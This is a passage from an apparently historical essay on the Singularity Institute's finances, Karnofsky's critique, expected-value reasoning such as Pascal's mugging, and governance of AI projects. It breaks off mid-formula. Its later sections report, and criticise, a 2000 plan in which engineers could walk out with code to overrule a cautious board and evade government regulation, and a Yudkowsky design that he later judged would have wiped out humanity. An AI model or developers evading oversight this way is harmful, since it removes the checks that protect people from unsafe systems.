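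Large sums can also have a higher return than small ones. Muehlhauser thought starting a team to work on Friendly AI would take at least a few million dollars a year, as well as enough talented mathematicians who cared about the problem. If a smaller team would achieve almost nothing, the gift that makes the team possible is worth far more than the ones before it. Thiel's argument for small sums would then be wrong, at least for this project. But by Muehlhauser's account money alone wasn't enough, and in 2011 Murray and his colleagues had said they didn't yet have the right team.

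### Karnofsky's case against giving

GiveWell tried to estimate marginal returns for the charities it studied. It asked whether a charity had "room for more funding", meaning that the charity could do more good with more donations.

Karnofsky, who years later helped direct much larger grants to the institute, was sympathetic to its cause from the start. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments that August, he said it bothered him that most arguments for giving to such charities would sound equally good regardless of their proposals or staff. A donor can agree with Yudkowsky about the stakes and still want to know what the institute's staff would do with the money.

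At the 2011 interview, Karnofsky said he saw few impressive achievements, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. He suggested patents, publications or commercial products. Murray and his colleagues replied that they had often changed direction, and that Flare might have become impressive if Yudkowsky hadn't decided it was the wrong problem. They also worried that publishing useful knowledge about AI could help somebody build a dangerous one. Karnofsky thought that harmless products, such as translation software, would bring in money and prestige and test whether the institute's people were as capable as they believed.

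This was a demanding test for an organisation with four salaried employees. The organisation could not afford enough programmers to build a competitive translation program, and Karnofsky wanted to see results of this kind before recommending that anyone pay for more staff. Still, his request for evidence was reasonable, and some of the evidence he suggested, such as better publications or stronger endorsements, would have cost much less.

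The institute could have answered the question about funding with little effort by listing what it would buy. In April 2011 a reader of *SIAI Fundraising* asked for such a list, preferably with an example of a promising person with good ideas whom the institute would hire if it had the money. The following January, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that the institute had first implied it had no room for more funding and had since implied that it did, but hadn't shown any interest in explaining this to him in detail. That July, Muehlhauser named some projects he thought the institute could carry out with enough funding, including a scholarly wiki on the risks of AI, written by dozens of part-time researchers, and a document setting out the open problems in Friendly AI. He didn't give the cost of each project there.

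Karnofsky published his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. Much of it concerned the institute's theory of AI, which he thought more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it. If he was right about that, better management would have made things worse. The rest was about whether the people at the institute were worth backing.

He had read most of the institute's writing without finding a clear answer to his three basic objections. He thought this reflected badly on a group whose job included explaining the danger to the public. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, although the institute's purpose was to work out how to make an AI friendly. They also seemed to consider themselves unusually rational, and he worried that this led them to blame their critics' reasoning instead of re-examining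 their own. He enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but he thought that writing well about rationality, like writing well about basketball, didn't prove that the author was good at it.

Karnofsky wasn't impressed by Thiel's support either. He had seen no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and after watching him speak, he suspected that Thiel mainly wanted faster innovation. Thiel's remarks in the 2011 appeal partly answer this, since he speaks of research into making AI friendly to humans rather than hostile, but he was endorsing the aim and the people, not any particular theory of how to do it.

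Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating. But he found the argument for giving it some funding stronger than the argument for giving it as much as it already had. He doubted that even the last part of its existing budget was doing any good, so he had no reason to expect more from another million. He and the institute's leaders both rejected the idea that a tiny chance of success would be enough to justify a gift.

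He suggested that donors put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which they can recommend grants later. If they made clear they were saving the money for work on existential risk, the institute or a competitor would have a reason to earn it. Muehlhauser pointed out that the charity holding the account has no legal duty to follow the donor's wishes, although it often does.

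### What the reforms cost

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed that the criticisms of the institute's past competence were correct. In a comment, he listed what had changed since the institute hired him in September 2011. At that time it had no strategic plan, working donor database or record of how staff spent their time, and it hardly tracked the cost of its major projects. It had since fixed all of these problems. He said this showed only that the institute was finally reaching a basic level of organisation, not that it looked great.

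Yudkowsky replied that the improvements "would not and could not have happened" without more funding than in earlier years. If every donor had waited for the improvements before giving, the institute could not have made them. This is a serious objection to Karnofsky's advice, since an institute that can't pay people to carry out reforms will struggle to show donors any.

Muehlhauser, whose work Yudkowsky was defending, publicly disagreed with him. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote of the changes. Some had cost very little, including the database, the strategic plan, the monthly progress reports, the work logs and some staff dinners. Others, such as the new website and proper bookkeeping, had cost less than earlier expenses such as Ben Goertzel's AI research and apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

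His estimates of his own time support him. The strategic plan took him more than a hundred hours, a list of research problems took 16, and four other reference documents took 10 to 25 hours each. At his later pay of $15.38 an hour, that time comes to roughly $2,400 to $3,300, not counting the time of the colleagues he consulted. This is at most about half of one percent of what the institute spent in 2010.

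Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over. He read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the same problem before, and did what they said. Most of the institute's advisers told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He said the donor database, the expense tracking and much of the rest came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

Yudkowsky then explained that he hadn't meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He had known he couldn't run the institute himself, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded. He said the funding had kept the institute going until it found Muehlhauser and could take a chance on him.

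This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Muehlhauser counted what the reforms cost once a capable person was there to make them, while Yudkowsky also counted the cost of finding that person. Suppose the institute had to try out five people at $10,000 each to find one who was good at the job. A strategic plan that took $1,500 of his time would then have depended on $50,000 of earlier spending. But this explains only why the institute needed some money, not why nobody already on the staff bought the book.

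Someone who knew the fellows programme said that Anna Salamon had read beginners' guides while running it, but had chosen books on management and productivity because she knew she lacked those skills. By this account, the programme was trying to do so much else that she didn't notice she also needed to learn how to run a nonprofit. This is close to Yudkowsky's warning about shoestring operations, because staff with no spare time may overlook a cheap solution.

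Another commenter had seen the same pattern at the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikimedia UK and an Australian music association. He said that charities often take years to make changes that look simple and obvious afterwards, and that everyone involved feels stupid. Someone else guessed that most charities as badly run as the institute soon close because they don't find a donor like Peter Thiel to keep them open.

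### The theft

In its tax filing for 2009, the institute reported that somebody had stolen $118,803, which was 22% of the year's budget. Without the theft, by Karnofsky's and Willey's figures, the institute would have finished the year with about $90,000 more than it started with.

Muehlhauser put the theft in 2010, which must be a mistake. Readers of *SIAI Fundraising* recalled that Vassar had emailed supporters about it in December 2009, and one found a report of an arrest dated 10 December. Muehlhauser himself called it the 2009 theft in his later reply to Karnofsky. The arrest report put the loss at $51,000, less than half the final figure, so the institute probably didn't yet know how much was missing.

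The accounts also differ on who took the money. In the filing the institute blamed a contractor, but Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that two former employees were responsible. By then the institute had won judgments ordering both of them to repay everything they had taken, and had recovered several thousand dollars.

A small staff makes theft easier. Good financial control usually requires one person to make payments and another to check them, but an organisation with few employees may leave both jobs to the same person. According to one supporter, a single contractor had the access needed to take the money, and nobody was watching closely enough.

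But the institute could have monitored its accounts cheaply. A board member could have read the bank statements for free. A bookkeeper working ten hours a week at $30 an hour (a hypothetical rate) would have cost $15,600 a year, about 3% of the institute's 2009 budget. The stolen money would have covered the bookkeeper's pay for more than seven years.

The institute was also slow to change after it discovered the theft. It hired Willey that month, and Muehlhauser credited her with creating a real board that met monthly from February 2010. She began compiling monthly financial reports in December 2010, a year after the arrest. Yet he said the institute ignored its accountant's recommendations until September 2011. It could have afforded to follow them, since it had taken in $270,229 more than it spent in 2010. By May 2012 it had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people were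 checking them regularly, but it was still looking for a good bookkeeper.

### Poverty or disorganisation

The institute's bookkeeping was already weak when it had much less money. Its 2005 filing overstated its year-end balance of $95,105 by $70,179, apparently because it left out most of its programme spending. The next year's filing started from the correct balance, and nobody lost any money. The institute's income grew more than ninefold between 2004 and 2010, but its accounts remained a problem. If lack of money had been the main cause, they should have improved much sooner.

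A lack of money better explains other failings. Karnofsky complained that the staff spent little time on the theory of Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser answered that they had concentrated on attracting supporters because they couldn't yet pay for a research team. That is plausible for an institute spending half a million dollars a year on a project that needed several million. A lack of money only partly explains the shortage of good managers. The institute needed money to hire Willey and Muehlhauser, but it had been paying other people for years without getting the same results.

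It is harder to tell how many donors the disorganisation kept away. It certainly put off Karnofsky, and it made some of the staff uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. Muehlhauser recalled feeling this way when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, "because I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty".

People who saw only the tax filings often reacted differently. *SIAI* describes the theft and the filing errors but judges the finances sound. Its author had expected to find an organisation that lost money, and instead decided to donate. One reader had never given, partly because he assumed that a small staff with a large income must be paying itself very well. After seeing the figures, he sent ten dollars. The institute's failure to explain its finances deterred people like him more than the finances themselves did.

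The yearly totals don't settle the matter. Gifts fell by 12% in 2011, and the institute's winter appeal started badly, prompting a LessWrong post titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. But the institute had so few large donors that one person's decision could account for the whole fall. Thiel's gifts grew while the institute was at its most disorganised. The disorganisation probably deterred careful potential donors more than existing supporters, which would have left the institute even more dependent on people like Thiel.

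By the summer of 2012, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had been badly run and that its new leaders were an improvement, but they disagreed about what donors should do next. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to start a new one, because it already had supporters, skilled people and years of experience explaining a very strange cause. He admitted that it also had a bad reputation, which a new organisation wouldn't have. He wanted more money to continue the reforms, and observed that donors don't find such spending exciting.

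The timing gives each of them some support. The institute made most of the reforms before Karnofsky told donors to hold back, while its income was near its highest level so far. But the reforms began within months of the interview in which he told its staff that he wasn't convinced, and outside criticism may have helped bring them about. Supporters gave about 50% more in 2012 than in 2011, so nobody found out what the institute would have done if they had held back.

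## Whether enormous stakes justify enormous budgets

Some of the institute's supporters thought its poor management hardly mattered. They often told Karnofsky that its goal was important enough to make it "a good investment even at a tiny probability of success". If they were right, a weak institute with any chance of saving the future would be a better use of money than an excellent charity that saved a few thousand people, and nobody would need to settle whether the institute could use another million dollars well.

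### How much the future is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He counted about 10^13 stars and assumed that advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations a second out of each one. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 a second, so the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time, or about 10^38 lives a century. On these figures, roughly 10^29 possible lives are lost with every second of delay. Bostrom also made an estimate without simulations, in which ten billion biological humans live around each star and the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

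Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can bring space colonisation forward by decades at most. He reckoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, bringing the Singularity four days closer, which one Extropian had valued so highly in 2000, is worth about as much as reducing the risk by one part in ninety billion. This argument does not refute the Plan's case for hurrying, because Yudkowsky wanted speed to avoid a war.

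The conclusion depends on counting it as a loss if future people never exist. Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist now, or will exist anyway, matter. On that view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He put this loss in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, and thought someone who held the view would have no easy answer about where to give. The stakes become enormous again if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy a colonised universe, and Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1%. But those people would need the technology to arrive before they died, so the speed of development would matter too.

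If future people count, a project needs only a small chance of preventing extinction to do as much good as a health charity, as an invented example shows. Suppose the charity can save a life for $3,000, so that a million dollars saves 333 people. The table gives the chance of preventing extinction that a million-dollar gift would need to match that.

| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Chance the gift needs |
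|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 24 million |
| One century of biological humans across the supercluster | 10^23 | 1 in 3 × 10^20 |
| One century of simulated humans across the supercluster | 10^38 | 1 in 3 × 10^35 |

The first row is the least exotic and possibly the most useful to the institute, because it counts only people already alive. In a talk at a Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon estimated that research on AI risk saved eight existing lives per dollar in expectation. With seven billion people alive, that means a million dollars had about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing extinction. Even if her estimate were thousands of times too high, the research would still compete with the health charity.

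In the other rows, almost any budget passes. If Salamon was right about the first million dollars, a later million that did a trillion times less good would still easily do more good than the health charity in the second row. A donor who accepts these numbers has no reason to stop giving until extra money does essentially nothing or does harm.

### The opinion of future civilisations

Yudkowsky took this long view of the Singularity Institute's budget in 2012, during the argument over Muehlhauser's salary. He wrote that, if all went well, future intergalactic civilisations would think it incredibly stupid that low pay had wasted the staff's time. He added that it "would predictably look pretty stupid in retrospect" that humanity spent less than a million dollars a year on the institute. The board, he said, at least tried to avoid decisions that would make it look wilfully stupid to those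 civilisations. Muehlhauser had made much the same point about his long bus journeys to the eye doctor.

A commenter found this presumptuous, because he thought the institute wrote as if people could save the world by supporting it and would doom the world by refusing. He countered that its fears might be overblown, in which case the money could have saved children's lives, or that some other organisation might have a better chance of success. Muehlhauser asked where anybody had said all that. The commenter pointed to the future civilisations. He said the most likely reason for them to care about the institute's decisions was that it had saved them, and he thought this assumed that nobody better qualified would ever come along.

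The institute's defenders replied that it had never claimed certainty, and that anyone trying to make a difference always has to act under uncertainty. One of them, taking the future audience literally, argued that if civilisation survived, many people alive now would probably survive as uploads, and others would store, search and judge their memories, possibly including those of the bus journeys.

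The commenter overstated Yudkowsky's confidence, since Yudkowsky had written "assuming all goes well". But the commenter was right that the remark left something out, because future historians could agree that humanity spent absurdly little on AI safety in 2012 and still think the Singularity Institute was a poor place to put the money.

Let *V* be the value of the future, and let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which a million dollars would reduce existential risk at two organisations. The donor is comparing *aV* with *bV*, so the size of *V* doesn't affect which is better. If the institute would reduce the risk by one in ten million and a university group by one in five million, the university group should get the money, whether the future holds ten billion people or 10^38. A larger future increases the loss from choosing wrongly, which is a reason to investigate the organisations more carefully.

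Yudkowsky accepted the general point. In a later LessWrong comment, he wrote that comparing two such projects means estimating what a little more effort would achieve at each, preferably measured by the probability of a good outcome rather than by lives saved. Karnofsky also said that donors who care about a cause do not have to support an organisation just because it is the only one working on it.

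The mathematician John Baez, who had interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog, took the argument seriously but didn't know where to donate. In remarks that *People neglect small probability events* quotes, he granted that there probably were places where a donation had a low chance of doing an enormous amount of good. "But it would take me a while to find the one that I trusted," he wrote, and he hadn't put in the work. He also said, in the discussion under *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, that the interview had helped him decide against doing environmentalism in the customary sense.

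### Pascal's mugger

Yudkowsky had worried for years about how enormous numbers affect this kind of reasoning. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. The number 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Adding a third arrow gives a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

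The mugger's offer is hard to dismiss even though the mugger is almost certainly lying, because the stakes can outweigh the improbability. Yudkowsky was using a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest program describing it gets longer. But describing a vastly larger number takes only a few more symbols, so the mugger can increase the stakes much faster than the added complexity reduces the probability. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a decimal with as many zeros as the Bible has letters still gives pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3.

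Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why paying was wrong. His concern was AI rather than charity. He feared that an AI might act on such a calculation whatever the result, without the human instinct that something had gone wrong. One reader objected that the mugger was just as likely to kill people if he got the money as if he didn't. Another answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and that even a slight imbalance is enough for the mugger's argument to work.

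Robin Hanson suggested a solution in the comments, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". Very few people can decide the fate of *N* others, so a story that puts someone in that position should be judged less probable, roughly in proportion to *N*. The penalty then cancels out the enormous number. Yudkowsky objected that it might rule out such stories even when they were probable enough to act on. An astronomer who sees a large asteroid heading for Earth shouldn't doubt her telescope because so many future lives are at stake. The dispute mattered to the institute because a penalty strong enough to defeat the mugger also counts against the belief that a dozen people in California can affect 10^38 lives.

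In the philosophy paper *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a free pint in a pub. He doesn't need magic, because he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an ordinary action will affect it, which makes his argument much closer to a fundraising appeal.

The satirical Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduces the institute's early web page is about "grey goo", self-replicating nanobots that kill everyone on Earth, and the early transhumanist case for rushing to build a friendly AI first. The post supposes that the future could contain 10^52 lives and that the chance of saving them is 1 in 10^40, which gives a trillion expected lives. At $3,000 each, it concludes, humanity should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion, more than twenty years of the world's entire economic output, or even an infinite amount, since there is some chance that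 the number of future lives is infinite. The writer then claims at least a 1 in 10^48 chance of building a friendly AI within twenty years on $1 million a year, and invites funders to ask for bank details.

The project is a bargain by the post's own figures. A 1 in 10^48 chance of saving 10^52 lives amounts to 10,000 lives saved in expectation, and the project costs at most $20 million, or $2,000 per expected life saved.

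The joke is a fair criticism of the supporters Karnofsky kept meeting, who thought any chance at all was enough. It is less fair to Yudkowsky, who never asked for money on the basis of a 1 in 10^40 chance. In 1999 he had put humanity's chance of surviving at no more than 30%, and his mistake was being far too confident in a forecast with very little support. One reader of the post similarly thought that people who argue this way trust the conclusion too much because expected value is mathematical, even though they are applying it to an informal argument.

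### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky tried to explain what goes wrong. He compared two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second, despite its lower average, because three reviews are weak evidence.

The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment lowers the first restaurant's rating to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a "prior", which is what someone expects before seeing evidence about the particular case.

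Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value in a similar way. Suppose a donor's prior for the value of an action is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero, and the error in the estimate is also normally distributed. The best guess after seeing the estimate is then

adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

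If a prior has a standard deviation of 1, in the donor's chosen units, and an estimate of 1,000 has an error with a standard deviation of 1,000, the adjusted value is 1,000 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

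When the error grows along with the estimate, a more extravagant claim is worth less. This is how Karnofsky deals with the mugger, who gains nothing by threatening more people. It also explains why he thought the usual allowances for error were much too small. A donor who assumes the estimate of 1,000 is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values it at 0.1, a hundred times the adjusted value. The same donor values the estimate of a million at 100, though its adjusted value is one millionth.

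A large estimate can remain large after the adjustment if the evidence is good, as the third row shows. Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated analyses support, because the analyses' errors tend to cancel out. A hundred independent estimates of 1,000, each as rough as the one in the example, would raise the adjusted value from 0.001 to 0.1.

Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula and said he couldn't usefully put a number on his own prior for charities. He also worried that if donors simply follow the highest estimate, charities have a strong incentive to announce ambitious goals and withhold details that might lower the figure.

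### Whether the prior was too narrow

The answer of 0.001 owes a great deal to the prior. Keep the estimate and its error at 1,000 and change only how widely the donor expects the value of actions to vary:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Adjusted value of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 |

A donor whose normal prior has a standard deviation of 1 has almost ruled out a value of 1,000 before looking at any evidence. On a bell curve that narrow, even a value of 10 is more than 10^21 times less likely than a value near zero. Carl Shulman pointed out that a normal prior makes extreme values too rare. It gives odds of only one in hundreds of billions for anything seven standard deviations above the mean, yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. Toby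 Ord, a philosopher who had co-founded the charity recommender Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments on GiveWell's post that donors should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but he thought a normal distribution was the wrong shape for a case like the mugger's.

The reasoning is easier to follow if we replace the bell curve with an all-or-nothing bet, in which the project is worth either exactly the estimated 1,000 or zero. To arrive at an expected value of 0.001, the donor would have to give the estimate a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Some projects deserve odds that long, but the donor ought to be able to explain why this one does.

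Karnofsky answered that every model is a simplification, and that his broad conclusion would hold for any reasonable prior in which the chance of achieving at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. His critics on LessWrong accepted this but thought the chance might fall only slightly faster. In one of their examples, impacts a hundred times as large are a thousand times as rare. The larger impact then starts at a ten-to-one disadvantage in expected value, which fairly ordinary evidence can overcome.

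This seems right, and it makes the formula look much weaker than the principle behind it. A wider prior only makes evidence count for more, though, so it doesn't help an institute that has none. Karnofsky's main complaint in 2012 was that he had looked for evidence and found little. In reply to the critics, he wrote that the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies a donation nor shows that it is a good one.

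Muehlhauser, the institute's former director, also accepted that donors have to correct their estimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, he explained that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that was too high. Suppose ten charities do no good, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking one will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Muehlhauser's correction together with Karnofsky's, although Karnofsky hadn't mentioned the curse directly.

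### Small chances and small shares

The institute's leaders also said that they did not rely on tiny probabilities. As evidence, Karnofsky cited comments by Vassar and Yudkowsky and the interview with Baez. Yet *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* quotes a passage from that interview that sounds like the argument they rejected, in which Yudkowsky said that even a large chance of saving many of the world's species was "just about impossible to trade off against tiny probabilities" of saving intelligent life.

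His LessWrong comment on comparing projects offers a way to reconcile the two. In it, he judged whole projects by the rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts. An average extra dollar can account for only a tiny slice of probability, but he didn't consider that a case of Pascal's Wager.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who gives $1,000 funds one part in 100,000 of it and, on a simple average, buys a one in a million chance of success. Voting also gives each person only a small chance of affecting the result. If 100,000 people each gave $1,000, they would fund the whole project and its 10% chance of success. The mugger, however, would almost certainly still be lying even if 100,000 people paid him. The case for giving depends on whether the whole project has a realistic chance, so a donor needs evidence for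 the 10% estimate before calculating their own share of it.

Later defenders of AI safety made a similar complaint about the comparison with Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to people using the name for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that nobody could tell whether an AI charity reduced the odds of doom by a minuscule fraction or by a vastly smaller one. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) agreed that such reasoning was shaky but replied that the AI risk movement didn't depend on it or use it very often. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports asking people who work in AI safety for the chance of human extinction within a decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but never one in a sextillion.

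Those are estimates of the danger, but a donor also needs to estimate the chance that a particular project will reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% can still think a given institute is very unlikely to change it.

In 2012 Karnofsky put the chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%. That doubt alone wasn't large enough to settle the matter. If the distinction had a 5% chance of mattering, and counting only people alive today, another million dollars would match the health charity if it then had about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of making the difference. An optimist could believe that without relying on astronomical numbers. But Karnofsky also thought that if the institute's work affected the risk at all, it would probably increase it, and in that case the enormous stakes were a reason to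 give nothing.

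## Who controls a well-funded project, and what if its plan is wrong

Karnofsky thought that more money might help the institute do something dangerous. When Yudkowsky wrote the Plan twelve years earlier, he had worried instead that its funders would stop the institute from going ahead.

### A board that loses its nerve

In the Plan, Yudkowsky described a nightmare in which the institute tells its board of directors that it has a working seed AI and is almost ready to run it. The directors are funders who once thought the Singularity sounded cool but never adjusted to it emotionally, and they lose their nerve when they have to decide. If the engineers are really unlucky, the directors also start changing the design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", like the rules that forbid robots in Isaac Asimov's stories from harming people.

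He thought people had an instinct to do something, even the wrong thing, whenever anything important was at stake. A frightened board might also stop the AI research and turn to uploading, which he estimated would arrive thirty years after nanotechnology.

His first answer to who should decide how to program the final AI was "Well, me, of course." He thought other people could also accept leaving the decision to whoever knew the most about the AI, since that person would decide about any other feature of its architecture. He said it might not be him, and that finding a replacement was one of his lifelong ambitions. Such a person might not share his philosophy, but he thought somebody who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and that was enough for him.

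He expected to sit on the board himself and still wanted it to have as little power as possible. In his experience, other people used power to mess up your life, and somebody could take any power he collected and use it against him. He also didn't want Singularitarians to vote on the AI's design, because a vote would only give the power to whoever chose the voters.

### The right to walk out

Yudkowsky's solution was to make the institute replaceable. The code would be open source, so the board couldn't withhold it. Contracts would let the staff resign together and join another organisation without penalty. The institute would publish its accounts and anything else it could publish without hurting anyone. Departing staff could also take private information, such as lists of contacts at foundations, though for the most sensitive material ten or more of them might have to ask together. If the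 board interfered badly enough, the engineers could reply, "We'll pack up our code and leave." (OpenAI's employees made a similar threat to their board in 2023.)

He didn't think leaving would be easy. The old institute would keep its reputation, grants and web address, and the board would still control everyone's pay day to day. But the possibility of leaving would limit the damage a bad board could do. He also expected open accounts to bring in donations, because people could see how much money a project had and what it still needed.

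These safeguards fit badly with his fundraising plans. He admitted that engineers who left would have to persuade at least one major funder to back them, especially if they needed a supercomputer. Yet he preferred to find a donor so rich that the institute could stop worrying about money. If that donor sits on the board and pays for the supercomputer, engineers who leave can take the code but have nothing to run it on, so the threat of leaving works only if a second very rich donor is available.

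The open-source scheme, the most important safeguard, was gone within seven months. The institute opened without it, so the board might be able to keep the code after all. In his note about the change, Yudkowsky doesn't offer the engineers any other protection.

A right to leave also lets staff continue a dangerous project after a sensible board stops it. Suppose the directors correctly refuse to run an AI with a serious flaw. The engineers who built it, and who still believe in it, need only one rich backer who agrees with them to continue the work elsewhere.

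The Plan left governments little chance of stopping the project. Yudkowsky wanted to oppose any attempt to regulate AI development and to evade any regulations that passed. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several offshore locations and being ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a country banned AI research completely, the programmers might have to go underground and contribute anonymously.

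### Engineering questions

Yudkowsky defended this arrangement by arguing that the deep policy questions about the Singularity were "ultimately, engineering questions". He accepted that engineers might make mistakes, but thought treating the matter as politics was more dangerous. If Singularitarians could vote on the AI's goals, he asked, why not the board, the government or every television commentator?

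He was partly right. A vote can't settle whether a rule will have the intended effect once a machine much more intelligent than the rule's writers starts interpreting it, because that is a technical question. Asimov got many of his plots from robots that obey the laws and cause trouble anyway, so a director who insisted on those laws would have been doing bad engineering.

Suppose an engineer correctly reports that an AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Somebody still has to decide whether to run it. The decision depends on how likely humanity is to survive without the AI, how much the possible benefits are worth, and whether a small group may take such a risk on behalf of six billion people who have never heard of it. An engineer may know more than most people about the first question, but has no special authority on the other two.

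Yudkowsky asked, if the question was political, who had given him and his colleagues the power to settle humanity's fate. Nobody had, and treating it as an engineering question would not have given them that power either, so this is more an argument against the whole project than against voting.

By 2008 he no longer thought the designer's wishes should settle the matter. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a benevolent superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world and then fades into the background. He added that he was "barred from programming" any such preference directly into a Friendly AI.

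### What Yudkowsky took back in 2008

A bigger problem with his assurance that an expert wouldn't do anything blatantly suicidal is that Yudkowsky knew the most about the seed AI in 2000, and he later decided that his early design would have killed everybody.

Yudkowsky told the story in two blog posts five days apart. In the first, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled that in 2002 he was comparing human intelligence with natural selection. When he put a draft online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's ideas about AI looked very similar to his ideas about the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for people to build. He later regarded this reply as an excuse.

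A science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. It was about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes without any thought. He now had three examples to compare, and he saw that each narrows the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. Such a process can steer towards any outcome, depending on the measure of success built into it, and being powerful does not make it steer towards a good one.

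Around the time of the Plan, Yudkowsky thought that if moral truths existed, a superintelligence would probably discover them. On that view, a cautious board's rules could only get in the way. According to his 2008 account, he still saw benevolent goals mainly as a precaution when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* a year later.

He later re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would "definitely, no two ways about it" have wiped out the human species. Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He had missed this for six years, and the Plan dates from the middle of that period.

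The second post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), is about his reasons for pressing on. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, claiming that he had allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake and that the risk was worth taking. Looking back, he thought that going ahead would have killed him, and that he had never really believed it could. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, he assumed that the Singularity itself couldn't go wrong. He wrote that the only thing that could have saved him was refusing to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe.

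He wouldn't confess to having almost destroyed the world, because that would have made him sound too important. He also wouldn't excuse himself because he had no code to run, since he had fully intended to write it. In both posts he judged the old proposals only as far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events, or even the year.

Neither post mentions the Plan or says the institute should have had less money. Yudkowsky still meant to build an AI once he knew how.

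*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critique, argues that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The critic grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else, and has since said that a second version would either drop the claim about how much people should defer to him or defend it better. One bad case is enough to count against the Plan's rule. The person who knows the most about a design is often its inventor, who is not usually the first to notice that it is a mistake.

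### What full funding would have bought in 2000

If a donor had given the institute $100 million in 2000, the money would most likely have paid for a large amount of software that never became a mind. Yudkowsky himself wasn't sure that the design was coherent, and if it wasn't, its faults would have protected everyone from its goals. But the money would also have paid for good engineers, who could have fixed those faults.

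A simple formula shows what the money does if it has any chance of working. Let *s* be humanity's chance of surviving without the AI, and *g* its chance of surviving if the AI runs. Let *q* be the amount by which the money raises the chance that the engineers finish the AI and run it. The money then changes humanity's chance of survival by
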